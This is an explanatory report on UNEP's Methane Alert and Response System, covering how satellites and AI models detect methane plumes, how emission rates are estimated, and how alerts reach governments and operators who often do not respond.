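# UNEP's Methane Alert and Response System and its unanswered alerts

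## Methane super-emitters and the UN's alert system

The Methane Alert and Response System (MARS) is a free service of the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP). Its analysts look for large methane releases in satellite data and alert the governments and some of the companies concerned, so that someone can stop the leak. Satellites now pick up a major leak within days, but only 13 per cent of the alerts lead to any response, according to Global Issues' *Satellites can now spot methane leaks in real time* (2026), a UN News story. Recipients do not have to respond. Similarly, outside observers can photograph AI data centers from orbit, but nobody has to act on what they find.

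### Methane and its largest sources

Methane is the main component of natural gas. It also comes from cattle, flooded rice fields, rotting waste and coal seams. Human activity causes about 65 per cent of world emissions. *Secretary-General’s call to action on methane* (Logan, 2026) attributes 42 per cent of the human share for 2024 to agriculture, 38 per cent to fossil fuels and 20 per cent to waste. Methane accounts for roughly a third of present warming, second only to carbon dioxide.

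Over the 20 years after its release, a tonne of methane has about 80 times the warming effect of a tonne of carbon dioxide. The multiple is lower over longer periods because chemical reactions remove methane from the air after about a decade on average, whereas carbon dioxide takes centuries to leave. Mining coal for steelmaking emits around 12 million tonnes of methane a year, which Logan converts to the equivalent of 324 million tonnes of carbon dioxide on a 100-year horizon. UNEP's *An Eye on Methane 2025* (2025) gives nearly 990 million tonnes for the same methane, which fits a 20-year horizon. Both figures are valid, but the shorter horizon suits estimates of warming over the next few decades. UNEP's frequent comparisons with car emissions evidently use it too, since the figures match only at the higher multiple.

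Methane's short lifetime also means that emission cuts take effect quickly. When a leak stops, most of its methane disappears from the air within a couple of decades, and the concentration falls. Shutting down a source of carbon dioxide only avoids adding to the carbon dioxide already in the air.

Methane emissions are cheapest to cut in the fossil fuel industry. Oil, gas and coal released more than 124 million tonnes of methane in 2025, about 80 million from oil and gas. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates in *No sign that global energy-related methane emissions fell in 2025* (2026) that existing technology could avoid around 70 per cent of fossil fuel methane emissions. Avoiding more than 35 million tonnes of that would have no net cost, because the captured gas is worth more than it costs to capture.

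A super-emitter is a single source that releases methane at a very high rate. Programmes set different thresholds, and UNEP uses the term rather loosely for large leaks in general. In practice the minimum is about 100 kilograms an hour, because the satellites detect nothing below that rate.

Analysts usually give the rate of a large source in tonnes per hour. One tonne an hour is 8,760 tonnes a year. UNEP calculated that each day of 19 leaks with a combined rate of 52 tonnes an hour had the same near-term climate effect as driving more than 24,000 cars for a year. By that conversion, a source that leaks one tonne an hour all year matches the annual driving of about 170,000 cars, and a source at the satellites' detection limit matches about 17,000.

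An hourly rate, though, doesn't show how much methane a source emits over time. The largest measurements of 2025 that Logan reproduces from UNEP's data include 984 tonnes an hour in Pakistan and 649 in Algeria. The release in Pakistan was almost certainly a short burst, because a year at that rate would total more than 8.6 million tonnes, over a tenth of what all the world's oil and gas operations emit. The Lomas Los Colorados landfill near Santiago, Chile, averages under 12 tonnes an hour but emits continuously. Its yearly total of more than 102,000 tonnes made it the largest human-made source detected so far in a UNEP analysis described in Envirotec's *UN satellite methane monitoring will now include landfills and coal mines* (2026).

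Super-emitters are an attractive target for climate policy because there are few of them and each has an owner. A leaking pipeline has one operator, who may need only to replace a part, whereas a change in cattle feed has to reach millions of farmers. The largest hotspots emit as much methane in a year as entire countries. Still, satellites detect only a fraction of all emissions. By May 2026, 41 sources had stopped emitting after MARS alerts. Together they had released about 1.2 million tonnes of methane since early 2023, according to The Chemical Engineer's *UN satellite programme curbs more than 40 methane ‘super-emitters’ since 2023* (2026). That is about 1 per cent of what the fossil fuel industry emits in a single year.

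### Plumes, sources and flares

A plume is one satellite observation of a cloud of methane drifting from a source. The source is the facility or piece of equipment that emits the gas. A source that leaks for months can produce many plumes, so any count of alerts depends on whether it counts plumes or sources. *Three years of UNEP's Methane Alert and Response System* (Irakulis-Loitxate, Demeter and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments and companies were notified of more than 5,600 plumes from over 1,500 oil and gas sources in 34 countries, an average of between three and four plumes per source.

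Oil and gas companies release gas on purpose as well as by accident. They either vent it, letting it out unburned, or flare it, burning it at the end of a pipe or stack. An operator may flare gas for safety, or because an oil well also produces gas and there is no pipeline to carry it to buyers. Companies flared about 150 billion cubic metres in 2024, roughly as much gas as Africa consumes in a year.

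Flaring wastes gas but is much less harmful than venting it. Burning a tonne of methane produces about 2.75 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while venting it has the same near-term warming effect as about 80 tonnes of carbon dioxide. When a flare goes out, it vents all the gas it should be burning, and people on the ground may not notice because methane is colourless and odourless. In June 2025, strong winds extinguished a flare in Libya's Zaggut basin, and methane escaped for about four hours before the operator could relight it.

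### UNEP and its methane programmes

UNEP launched the International Methane Emissions Observatory (IMEO), which runs MARS, at the G20 meeting in late 2021. IMEO gathers methane measurements and passes them to people who can reduce emissions. It also funds field studies (46 by September 2025) and publishes its data on the Eye on Methane website. It has trained nearly 2,000 engineers, regulators and others to use such data. The European Commission, the governments of Germany, Australia, Japan and Canada, and several philanthropic funders pay for the work.

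Companies take part through the Oil and Gas Methane Partnership 2.0 (OGMP 2.0), UNEP's voluntary reporting scheme. Members agree to report their methane emissions and to improve the quality of their figures over several years, through five levels. At Levels 1 to 3, a company estimates its emissions from generic factors based on what each type of equipment typically releases. At Level 4, it produces figures specific to its own equipment, using direct measurement or detailed engineering calculations. At Level 5, it also measures emissions from whole sites and reconciles them with the total of the equipment figures. By November 2026 the scheme had 164 members with about 43 per cent of world oil and gas production, according to EcoPortal's *El PNUMA anuncia en la COP31 el bloqueo de 46 grandes fuentes* (2026).

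Outside observation is still needed alongside these reports. In 2025 the members, which account for around two fifths of world production, together reported 2.5 million tonnes of methane, about 3 per cent of the 80 million tonnes that oil and gas operations are thought to emit. Part of the difference may arise because members do emit less for their share of production, as they own a larger share of offshore fields, which emit less than onshore ones. But UNEP acknowledges a substantial gap between the emissions members report and those observed in scientific studies. Most of the remaining producers do not report to UNEP. In October 2026 the UN was still warning that companies did not properly measure the methane from more than half of world oil and gas production, according to RTL Lëtzebuerg's *Méi schiedlech wéi Kuelendioxid* (2026).

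Under the Global Methane Pledge, which dates from the 2021 UN climate summit in Glasgow, 159 countries and the European Union undertake to cut world methane emissions by at least 30 per cent between 2020 and 2030. The Pledge is a non-binding political commitment. Its target is collective, and no country has a quota, according to Health Policy Watch's *World falls far short of methane cut targets halfway to 2030 deadline*. A government can therefore leave a particular leak alone without breaking the Pledge. According to Logan, current national plans would cut emissions by 8 per cent. A later estimate, in IIASA's *Getting back on track to reduce methane emissions* (2026), is 11 per cent if governments carry out their plans in full.

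UNEP cannot force anyone to act on an alert, because it is a programme of the UN General Assembly and not a regulator. It can collect data, notify governments and companies, publish its findings (including which alerts went unanswered), train officials and offer technical help. It cannot inspect a site on its own authority, order an operator to repair a pipeline, or fine anyone for ignoring an alert. A June 2026 press release describes recipients as "encouraged to investigate, share information, and act" (UNEP, 2026). In the same release, UNEP's executive director, Inger Andersen, says that countries and operators "must act", but she is referring to a moral obligation.

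### From announcement to full operation

Published accounts give different start dates for MARS, which refer to different events. A UN News article carried by Global Issues, *Most major methane leak alerts ignored despite climate threat* (2025), gives 2022. UNEP put the launch in 2023 in a June 2026 release, and described the system as "fully operational in 2024" in a July release, which UNRIC published as *AI helping UN detect methane emissions* (2026).

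UNEP announced MARS in November 2022 at COP27, the UN climate conference in Egypt. According to ESA's *Sentinel-5P data used in new methane detection system* (2022), the plan was to start with very large sources in the energy sector and gradually add coal, waste, livestock and rice. A pilot phase began in January 2023, and IMEO used it to work out procedures with governments and operators before making any data public. The system became operational on 1 December 2023, according to UNEP's *MARS frequently asked questions*. By February 2026, IMEO had sent more than 5,000 alerts. At COP31 in Antalya in November 2026, UNEP said emissions had been stopped or reduced at 46 major sources in 13 countries, according to Sustainability Online's *Action to address methane emissions continues to accelerate* (2026).

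Extending MARS beyond oil and gas took longer than the rest. Satellites had recorded methane from coal mines and landfills all along, and about a quarter of the 14,638 plumes in UNEP's 2025 count came from outside the oil and gas sector. UNEP had sent no alerts about these plumes. On 4 May 2026, it announced that MARS would also cover coal and waste. Down To Earth's *UN methane alert system expanded to coal and waste sectors* (2026) confirms the date.

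It is not entirely clear whether the new alerts then went out. In June UNEP wrote of its "recent expansion of MARS alerts to the coal and waste sectors", which suggests the expansion was complete, but in July it described the system as "currently expanding" to them. UNEP did not say how many coal or waste alerts it had sent in either statement, or in the original announcement, which is reproduced in Eco-Business' *Satellite methane alerts expanded to coal and waste sectors, UNEP announces*. Most likely, the expansion had begun by the middle of 2026 but was not finished.

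IMEO planned two kinds of alert for coal and waste sites. Some of their emissions come from faults, such as an unlit flare at a mine or a broken component in a landfill's gas-collection system, and for these IMEO planned rapid alerts like those it sends to oil and gas operators. Other sources emit methane during normal operation. A mine's ventilation shaft has to release methane to keep it from building up underground, and buried waste can give off gas for decades. For these sources IMEO planned quarterly updates with the location, the detections over time and an estimated emission rate. A useful reply to such an update would be more a plan for new equipment than a report of a repair.

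### From detection to repair

UNEP divides the work of MARS into detection, notification, response and tracking. A slightly finer division shows more clearly who has to do what:

1. **Detect:** IMEO finds a plume in satellite data.
2. **Attribute:** IMEO traces the plume to a particular facility.
3. **Notify:** IMEO sends an alert to the government and, if the operator belongs to OGMP 2.0, to the company.
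4. **Respond:** the recipient investigates and sends UNEP detailed information about the event.
5. **Repair:** the operator stops or reduces the emissions.
6. **Verify:** IMEO confirms the change, where it can with later satellite images.

IMEO carries out the first three steps and the last, while governments and companies are responsible for the response and the repair. An operator may fix a leak without replying to UNEP, or send a full explanation while the leak continues. As of 2025, two OGMP 2.0 members had replied to notifications about a poorly functioning flare on an offshore platform that their joint subsidiary operates in the Gulf of Thailand. The flare had not yet been fixed, but the companies confirmed that drone surveys had taken place and that a long-term plan was under way, with completion expected in 2026.

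## How a satellite image becomes a confirmed source

IMEO combines data from different satellites for MARS because those that cover the whole planet can't show which facility is leaking, and those that can pick out a single flare stack cover only a small area at a time. As of 2025, its alerts drew on 17 satellites from 11 missions, according to UNEP, and another 18 satellites supplied historical records.

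### From a region to a facility

The search for a new source can start with TROPOMI, an instrument on the European satellite Sentinel-5P. It maps methane over wide areas and shows where concentrations are unusually high, but its view is too coarse to identify a facility. The Dutch space research institute SRON analyses the data, and since mid-2025 MARS has received the plumes it finds. IMEO then looks for the same plume in sharper images. Each type of instrument has its own use:

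| Type | Examples | Coverage | Use in MARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area mappers | TROPOMI | Global, coarse | Flag a region with high emissions |
| Band imagers | VIIRS, Sentinel-3, GOES | Daily or near-constant, low sensitivity | Follow very large plumes, sometimes from start to finish |
| Multispectral (a few broad colour bands) | Sentinel-2, Landsat | Every two days together, 20–30 metre pixels | Watch known sites |
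| Hyperspectral (hundreds of narrow bands) | EMIT, EnMAP, PRISMA | Irregular or on request, 30–60 metre pixels | Find smaller plumes, also over difficult ground |
| Archives | Landsat 4, 5 and 7, GHGSat, MethaneSAT | As far back as 1982 | Show how long a source has emitted |

EMIT, a NASA instrument on the International Space Station, records all the land it passes over. The German satellite EnMAP and the Italian satellite PRISMA take images only of targets requested in advance, so they miss leaks where nobody expected them.

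Archived satellite images help to distinguish a brief accident from a chronic leak, which is harder for an operator to dismiss. EMIT first detected methane from the Kamil Field in Yemen in August 2022. IMEO then found 130 plumes from the same site in Sentinel-2 and Landsat images, the earliest from January of that year (Mateo-Garcia, Allen and colleagues, 2025, *Artificial intelligence for methane detection*). For one leak in Algeria, the record goes back to at least 1999.

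### How a plume shows up in sunlight

Methane absorbs some of the shortwave infrared sunlight that the ground reflects into space, which has somewhat longer wavelengths than visible light. *Fully Automatic Trace Gas Plume Detection* (Růžička, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) gives a weak absorption range of 1,650 to 1,700 nanometres and a stronger one of 2,100 to 2,440. Seen through a plume, the ground looks slightly darker at these wavelengths and about the same at others. The more methane in the light's path, the darker the ground looks.

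Sentinel-2 and Landsat each have two broad infrared bands useful for detecting methane, near 1,610 and 2,190 nanometres. Methane dims the second much more than the first. Analysts compare the two bands, then repeat the comparison with an earlier image of the same place without a plume. The ground's contribution should appear in both images and cancel out. The method works best over bright, uniform desert. It can go wrong if the ground has changed between the two dates, or if smoke, thin cloud or a cloud shadow appears in one of the images.

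EMIT splits light into 285 narrow bands, so software can look for methane's absorption pattern directly. A calculation called a matched filter compares each pixel's spectrum with that pattern and produces a map of excess methane. EMIT can detect smaller leaks than Sentinel-2 this way. But some surfaces absorb light in a similar way, and roads, solar panels, mountain ridges and dunes can look like methane on the map.

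### From a plume to an emission rate

Adding up the excess methane inside the plume gives its total mass, but the mass alone doesn't reveal how fast the source is leaking. On a still day the gas from a small leak builds up nearby, while a strong wind quickly carries off the gas from a large one. IMEO therefore uses the integrated mass enhancement method, which takes the wind into account:

Q = U × M / L

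Q is the emission rate, U the effective wind speed, M the excess mass of methane in the plume and L the length of the plume. The wind takes L / U seconds to carry gas from one end of the plume to the other. The source must emit a mass M in that time to keep the plume from shrinking.

Suppose a plume is 2,000 metres long and holds 600 kilograms of excess methane, and the effective wind speed is 3 metres per second. The wind carries gas the length of the plume in 667 seconds, or about 11 minutes. The source must therefore emit 0.9 kilograms per second, or 3.2 tonnes an hour, to sustain the plume.

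The emission rate Q is proportional to the effective wind speed U, so a given percentage error in U causes the same percentage error in Q. If the true effective wind speed in the example was 4 metres per second, the source was emitting 4.3 tonnes an hour, compared with 2.2 tonnes an hour at 2 metres per second.

Errors of this kind are hard to avoid, because IMEO doesn't have a weather station at every oil well. It takes the wind speed at ten metres above the ground from global weather datasets and converts it into an effective speed for the plume. The French company Kayrros, for example, multiplies the ten-metre speed by 0.34 and adds 0.44 metres per second, so a wind of 7.5 metres per second gives an effective speed of about 3. These conversion factors are estimates too. IMEO revised its own factors for EMIT during a blind test in 2025, according to the supplement to *Unlocking credible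 space-based methane sensing through a year-long single-blind test*, a preprint on that test. When IMEO applied the new factors to its earlier results, it got lower estimated rates from the same images.

The plume's outline also matters because it determines both M and L. Plumes fade gradually at the edges, so two analysts may draw the outline in different places.

### What the AI models do

From January to August 2025, MARS processed 137,786 images from Sentinel-2, 78,431 from Landsat and just under 8,000 from EMIT, EnMAP and PRISMA together. That is about 27,000 Sentinel-2 and Landsat images a month, and by early 2026 the monthly figure had reached about 50,000. Labelling one image by hand can take five minutes. At that pace, 50,000 images would take over 4,000 hours, a month's work for about 26 people, whereas Mateo-Garcia and colleagues describe a team of five.

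IMEO uses AI models to decide which images those analysts should look at. The model for Sentinel-2 and Landsat, MARS-S2L, is a neural network whose inputs are a new image, a similar cloud-free image of the same place from the previous three months, and wind data. It estimates the probability that each pixel belongs to a plume. Every day at 06:30 GMT, it processes the new images of more than 3,800 monitored sites.

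To train and test the model, seven analysts labelled 87,929 images of 1,315 sites, taken between 2018 and 2024. Only 5,534 showed a plume, so the team also inserted simulated plumes into clear images during training. It set aside all 43,529 images from 2024 for the test, including images of 697 sites that were not in the training data.

At the unseen sites the model found 78 per cent of the plumes and wrongly flagged 8 per cent of the plume-free images (its false positive rate). Only 227 of the 15,655 images contained a plume. The model found about 176 of these and raised nearly 1,180 false alarms, so just 13 per cent of the images it flagged showed a plume.

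IMEO could make the model stricter by raising its threshold. Over the whole test set, this makes about 69 per cent of the flags correct but reduces the share of plumes found from 79 to 58 per cent. IMEO prefers the looser setting because an analyst can delete a false alarm, whereas a plume that the model misses may never reach an analyst. Even with the false alarms, the model saves a lot of work, since an analyst without it would have to look through 22 times as many images to find 500 plumes.

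The test compares the model with plumes that IMEO's analysts had identified, so it doesn't count plumes that both missed. Controlled releases avoid this problem because the researchers know how much gas they let out. In images from two Stanford University experiments in 2021 and 2022, MARS-S2L detected every release above 3 tonnes an hour but only five of the 13 between 0.75 and 2 tonnes an hour. The samples are small, but they suggest that the model misses many moderately large leaks.

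A second model handles images from EMIT, EnMAP and PRISMA. *Operational machine learning for remote spectroscopic detection of CH4 point sources* (Růžička, Mateo-García and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model, trained mainly on 3,806 plumes from EMIT, also worked on images from the other two. MARS-S2L checks small squares around known sites, but this model searches whole scenes, which for EMIT are about 75 kilometres across. It can therefore find sources that nobody was monitoring, but it also has to handle the cities, rivers and mountains in between.

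The team tested it on 200 full EMIT scenes containing 311 plumes. A simple cut-off on the matched-filter map found 225 of the plumes but produced 79,273 false alarms. An earlier AI model reduced the false alarms to about 5,800 but found only 137 plumes on average. The new system averages the output of five models trained from different random starting values. Such models make different mistakes on unfamiliar terrain, and averaging removes many of them. The system found 207 plumes with 1,501 false alarms, which is 74 per cent fewer than the earlier model but still about seven for every real plume it found.

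In its first eleven months of use, the system processed 25,024 scenes and helped analysts confirm 2,851 plumes. Only 834 of these led to a notification. At the time, MARS sent alerts only about oil and gas sites, and it sends them only for recent plumes that it can trace to a facility.

### What analysts still check

The models produce too many false alarms for IMEO to send their output straight to governments. An analyst opens each candidate in a program called PlumeViewer, which shows the methane map next to ordinary colour images, the wind, maps of oil and gas equipment, and earlier images of the site. A real plume starts at a plausible source and stretches downwind. It also changes direction with the wind between images, unlike a road or a dune. The analyst deletes the false alarms and can redraw the outline of a real plume, after which the software recalculates the emission rate. At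 least two analysts verify each plume, and a third has to confirm it before IMEO notifies anyone.

Human reviewers also make mistakes. When Růžička, Thompson and colleagues ran an automatic system over two years of EMIT data, they found 157 methane plumes that human reviewers had left out. They conclude that reviewers may have missed at least 25 per cent of the large plumes. One reason is that analysts with little time concentrate on areas where they have found leaks before. They may also accept an ambiguous plume more readily if it lies next to a likely source. A third analyst doesn't fully prevent this, because all three see the same equipment in the image.

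The automatic system in that study adds a physical test. It compares the light inside each suspected plume with the light from similar ground just outside, and rejects the plume if the difference doesn't match methane's absorption pattern. In its first three months of daily use on EMIT data, it found 43 large methane plumes with hardly any false positives and no human review. Detection took about a day, compared with up to a few months under the manual process. But the system ignores many smaller or less certain plumes, so it supplements human analysts more than it replaces them.

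### Tracing the plume to an operator

An analyst attributes a plume by finding the point where it begins and comparing that point with infrastructure maps, commercial databases and earlier detections. The image pixels are 20 to 60 metres across, usually small enough to identify a particular facility. Since 2025, IMEO has also linked repeated plumes to a common source before sending an alert, so the recipient sees the history of one leaking site rather than separate events.

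The responsible company is harder to identify. No complete, up-to-date world database of oil and gas ownership exists, and facilities often change hands. Staff have to investigate each case, and Mateo-Garcia and colleagues say this is why IMEO can't fully automate its notifications. The formal notice therefore names a "potential owner and operator". It can give the right location for a leak but name the wrong company, and the gas keeps escaping while the mistake is sorted out.

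### What a recipient could dispute

The largest blind test of methane satellites so far shows how much a recipient can trust an alert. During 2025, Stanford researchers released methane 481 times at a site in Casa Grande, Arizona, timed to the passes of 11 satellites. *Satellites accurately detect methane emissions in large-scale test* (Heath, 2026) describes how fifteen teams in nine countries then analysed the images without knowing whether any gas was flowing or how much. IMEO was one of the teams.

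Detection rates varied widely by type of satellite. On clear days, instruments designed for methane detected 92 to 100 per cent of the plumes, according to *Spezielle Sensoren erfassen Methanwolken bei klarem Wetter nahezu lückenlos* (2026), idw's German press release on the study. Instruments designed for other purposes, including EMIT, EnMAP and PRISMA, detected 62 to 88 per cent, and general land scanners such as Sentinel-2 and Landsat detected 29 to 37 per cent. MARS alerts come mostly from these last two groups because, as of 2025, the system used the methane-specific satellites of GHGSat and Carbon Mapper only as archives. The methane-specific fleet is growing, and Carbon Mapper launched its second satellite, Tanager-2, in autumn 2026 (Schmeisser and Gordon, *The More We Look, the More We Find*, 2026).

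These percentages concern missed plumes, which give nobody a reason to reject an alert, whereas false alarms would. The press release attributes "79 per cent false alarms" to AI-based analyses, but it is unclear whether 79 per cent of the AI detections were false or AI analyses caused 79 per cent of all false alarms in the test. Either reading supports IMEO's practice of having people check every plume. Models also differ, and *Global monitoring of methane point sources using deep learning* (2026) reports that one from Google and NASA found five of seven releases in EMIT images and raised no false alarms at the test site. The test was easier than routine monitoring in one respect, because the teams knew where in the desert to look.

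A recipient who accepts that the plume was real can still question how long it lasted. Most satellites pass over around noon, and each image captures a single moment. The Libyan flare that went out for four hours in June 2025 would look much the same in one image as a flare that had been out for a year. Mateo-Garcia and colleagues had to assume a duration to estimate the methane from the 2,776 plumes that IMEO sent notifications about with the help of MARS-S2L between January 2024 and February 2026. The total was about 56,000 tonnes if each plume lasted three hours, and would be eight times as much if each lasted a full day.

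A later image without a plume, which an operator might also cite as proof of a repair, is weak evidence on its own. Even in good conditions, the satellites in the Arizona test could reliably detect a leak only if it reached about 50 to 200 kilograms an hour, which roughly fits UNEP's limit of 100. Sentinel-2 and Landsat are much less sensitive, and analysts have a 90 per cent chance of seeing a leak in their images only when it exceeds 2 tonnes an hour. A source that fell from 3 tonnes an hour to 1 could therefore seem to have stopped.

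Some governments could reasonably complain that they receive more than their share of alerts. Turkmenistan emits about 3 per cent of the world's methane from oil and gas production, by the IEA's estimate, but accounts for 1,374 of those 2,776 plumes. Russia emits more than 14 per cent and was notified of seven plumes. Turkmenistan's deserts are ideal for detection, while cloud, snow and dark ground hide leaks in much of Russia. The number of alerts a country receives is therefore a poor guide to its share of methane emissions.

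The emission rate is the easiest figure in an alert to challenge. Most estimates in the Arizona test were within 50 per cent of the true rate. At that accuracy, the estimate of 3.2 tonnes an hour in the example above could mean a true rate anywhere from 2.2 to 6.5 tonnes. Overestimates and underestimates largely cancelled out across the test, so a total for many leaks is more reliable than the figure for any one of them. The uncertainty hardly affects the decision to repair a leak, because a broken valve needs replacing at either end of that range. It would matter much more if a fine or a legal threshold depended on the rate.

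## How an alert reaches someone who can act

IMEO emails each alert to a government, usually one to seven days after the satellite took the image. The outcome then depends on people outside UNEP: a diplomat or official, a company manager, and often a field crew.

### What the alert contains

IEA's *Responding to Satellite Notifications from the Methane Alert and Response System*, guidance for governments that the agency wrote with IMEO in May 2026, includes a template of the alert. The alert is an email with a short report that gives each source's exact coordinates, the local date and time of each detection, the potential operator and the likely type of equipment, such as a transmission pipeline. Images of the plumes follow, each with the satellite's name and an emission rate with its margin of error.

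The report also gives the number of plumes IMEO has previously found at the source and a "persistency" rating based on the past six months. IMEO rates a source "sporadic" if it detected emissions in up to 20 per cent of its good-quality observations, "frequent" if it did so in 20 to 80 per cent, and "persistent" above that. If IMEO has too few clear images, it rates the source "undetermined", so a chronic leak under frequent cloud may look no worse than a new one.

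IMEO asks the recipient to acknowledge the alert, check the named operator and type of source, and send any early information about the cause. It also offers technical help from its own staff and partners such as the World Bank. One message can cover several facilities in the same country, so the official who receives it may have to contact several companies.

### Who receives it

IMEO sends the alert to the country's focal point, the official or office the government has named to receive alerts, and copies in the Permanent Representative, the country's diplomat at UNEP. It then alerts any OGMP 2.0 members that run the facility or own a share of it. If the operator isn't a member, UNEP asks the government to pass the alert on, although companies outside OGMP 2.0 can ask to receive alerts directly.

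By October 2025, 25 countries and six provinces or states had named focal points, according to UNEP:

| Region | Jurisdictions with a focal point |
|---|---|
| Africa | Algeria, Angola, Libya, Mozambique, Nigeria, South Africa |
| Americas | Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Mexico, United States |
| Middle East | Bahrain, Iraq, Kuwait, Oman, Yemen |
| Caucasus, Central and South Asia | Azerbaijan, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Turkmenistan, Uzbekistan |
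| Europe | Bosnia and Herzegovina, Ukraine |
| South-East Asia and Oceania | Australia, Malaysia |
| Provinces and states | Chubut, Neuquén, Río Negro and Santa Cruz (Argentina); Colorado and New Mexico (United States) |

Russia, Iran, Saudi Arabia and China, all large oil or gas producers, were not on the list. For early 2026, the IEA counts 24 countries and nine provinces or states, compared with 25 and six on that list.

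If a country has no focal point, the alert goes only to its Permanent Representative. This diplomat may have no contact with the oil industry, and IMEO relies on "the hope" that the alert will reach an official who does. If the country has no Permanent Representative either, UNEP's procedure provides no other government recipient. During the 2023 pilot, UNEP sent alerts only where it already had a government contact. Since the full launch, it has sent them to every country concerned, including those where nobody has agreed to handle them.

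Countries with a focal point respond to alerts about nearly a third of their sources, compared with 2 per cent for the 14 countries that have received alerts without having one. Nine of those 14 have never responded. The IEA attributes the difference to the focal points, but the comparison probably overstates their effect, because governments that name one are likely to have been more interested in methane already. Even so, sending an alert straight to the right office has an obvious advantage over relying on a diplomat to redirect it.

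Governments also choose very different people as focal points. Some name one official, while others name several across different bodies. Yemen's focal point works in the national oil company, so alerts reach the operator immediately, but the company is then investigating itself. Argentina's constitution gives the provinces ownership of natural resources, so provincial focal points deal with operators there. The IEA recommends that at least one focal point in each country have the power to demand a reply from oil and gas companies. It also suggests choosing bodies that already handle emergencies, such as civil protection authorities.

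### The five-step procedure for governments

The IEA and IMEO propose a procedure for what a government should do between receiving an alert and replying to UNEP. The focal point puts one person, the lead official, in charge of the case from start to finish. The deadlines depend on how urgent the case is:

| Step | What happens | Level 1 (urgent) | Level 2 (fast) | Level 3 (regular) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
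| 1. Assign and classify | The focal point chooses a lead official, who sets the urgency level and opens a case file | 24 hours | 48 hours | 72 hours |
| 2. Notify the operator | The official confirms who runs the site and contacts them | 24 hours | 48 hours | 72 hours |
| 3. Operator responds | The operator looks for the source, stops the leak or plans to, and returns a feedback form | 10 days | 20 days | 30 days |
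| 4. Verify | The official checks the form and follows up if necessary | 10 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| 5. Document | The official records the case and reports to IMEO | 8 days | 16 days | 24 days |
| Total | | 30 days | 60 days | 90 days |

Urgency depends first on the emission rate. Events above 5 tonnes an hour are Level 1, which covers the largest quarter of the events MARS has observed. About half of all events fall between 1.5 and 5 tonnes an hour, and the remaining quarter are smaller. For events of 5 tonnes an hour or less, the lead official also checks whether IMEO has seen earlier plumes at the same location. Repeat sources are handled faster than new sources of similar size.

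The thresholds are examples. A government can adjust them to the leaks it typically sees, or give a case higher priority because it is close to a town or poses a safety risk. A country with few alerts can treat them all as urgent. Some flexibility makes sense because a plume measured at 3.2 tonnes an hour could actually be above or below the 5-tonne threshold.

Suppose that on 1 March a satellite records a plume of 8 tonnes an hour from a gas processing plant. The operator is not a member of OGMP 2.0, but the country has a focal point, who receives IMEO's alert on 4 March. The rate makes this a Level 1 case, with these latest dates:

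- **5 March:** The lead official has classified the alert and opened a case file.
- **6 March:** The official has phoned and emailed the operator. (For Level 3 an email is enough.)
- **11 March:** The operator has found the source, a flare that has gone out.
- **16 March:** The operator has returned the feedback form.
- **17 March:** The official has checked that the form is complete.
- **19 March:** The official has decided whether the explanation is adequate.
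- **26 March:** The official has finished any follow-up, such as a site inspection.
- **30 March:** The case is in the government's database.
- **3 April:** The official has reported the outcome to IMEO.

Each deadline runs from the previous step, so an early delay pushes back every later deadline. If the flare stays out and the rate stays constant, the plant releases another 192 tonnes of methane for each day of delay.

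A government and an operator can meet all of these deadlines while the leak continues, because none of them is a deadline for the repair itself. The IEA wants operators to fix simple faults, such as an unlit flare, as soon as possible, and ideally to complete any repair within the 30, 60 or 90 days. If a repair requires a plant shutdown or a large investment, the operator can submit a plan with its own timetable, and the lead official periodically checks that the work is going ahead.

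### What legal powers the procedure needs

The guidance is non-binding, and the email that the IEA drafted for officials to send to operators reflects this. The email sets out what the company is "expected" to do by each date "to demonstrate good industry practice", without citing a law or mentioning a penalty.

The IEA advises governments to give focal points and other responsible authorities clear legal power to make operators reply to an alert, provide information and take measures to reduce the emissions. A government could do this by adopting the procedure as a regulation under its existing oil and gas law. Otherwise, an official who gets no form, or an incomplete one, can use only the enforcement powers already in national law. In the Argentine province of Neuquén, for example, companies need a permit to vent gas. When inspectors followed up an alert and found unpermitted venting, the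 authorities could order the company to stop within ten days.

Some of the recommended powers would be useful before any alert arrives. Governments can require companies to report where their facilities are, who manages them and whom to contact about a satellite detection. Without a register of these details, the lead official may spend the first days of an urgent case finding out who owns the plant. Officials also need the means to use their powers. An inspection, for example, may require a vehicle and a camera that can detect methane.

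### How the operator investigates and replies

The feedback form covers much of what a satellite can't show. In the first part, which IMEO wants back as quickly as possible, the operator confirms that the site is its own, states the cause, says whether the emissions have stopped and gives the dates of any action it took. The rest of the form covers the facility, the exact piece of equipment, the root cause and any plans for further work. The operator is also asked how long the release lasted, which IMEO otherwise has to assume.

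Another question is whether the company already knew about the emissions before the alert. If it did, it did not lack information, though the alert may still have added pressure to act. IMEO keeps the completed forms confidential, and the IEA suggests that governments promise to do the same so that companies are less reluctant to answer.

The Oil and Gas Climate Initiative (OGCI), an alliance of large oil and gas companies, published its *Satellite methane detection response playbook* (2025) for operators with little experience of outside alerts. The playbook first advises operators to choose one person to receive alerts before any arrive, and to tell the rest of the company who that is, because outsiders may write to an employee who has nothing to do with methane. Its six steps for responding to an alert are to assess it, find the source, repair the source, check the repair, prepare a reply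 and learn from the event.

An operator that follows the playbook first checks whether it has a facility or pipeline within about 100 metres of the plume. If not, it replies that the detection is unrelated to its operations, and it can tell the neighbouring company "if appropriate". If it does, it considers whether that facility or pipeline could emit methane, including during maintenance or a breakdown. If it could not, the operator can reply with its technical reasons and end the investigation.

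Both checks are reasonable but can go wrong. OGCI warns that many operators' maps use a different coordinate system from the alerts, which can shift a location by hundreds of metres, so a company's own leak can appear to be outside the 100-metre limit. OGCI also warns against ignoring wells that the company's database lists as inactive.

To find the source, the operator works out which equipment could release gas at the reported rate. Unless the alert gives a more precise range, OGCI assumes the true rate lies between half and twice the estimate. For the 8-tonne plume, the operator would first look for equipment that can release at least 4 tonnes an hour, such as a large flare, and leave small valves until later. If no single piece of equipment fits, several smaller leaks may have merged in the satellite image. Staff check maintenance logs and operating data first, and visit the site if these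 don't explain the plume.

The IEA recommends much the same investigation, but the two documents differ on what to conclude if nobody finds a leak. The IEA tells officials that MARS detections "are very rarely wrong" and that the source may have stopped emitting before anyone looked. OGCI also tells companies to treat detections as legitimate, but gives them more grounds for questioning one. For example, a plume may have drifted from elsewhere, and one that exactly follows a road may be a false alarm. These are sensible checks, but a company that wants to avoid a repair could use them as excuses.

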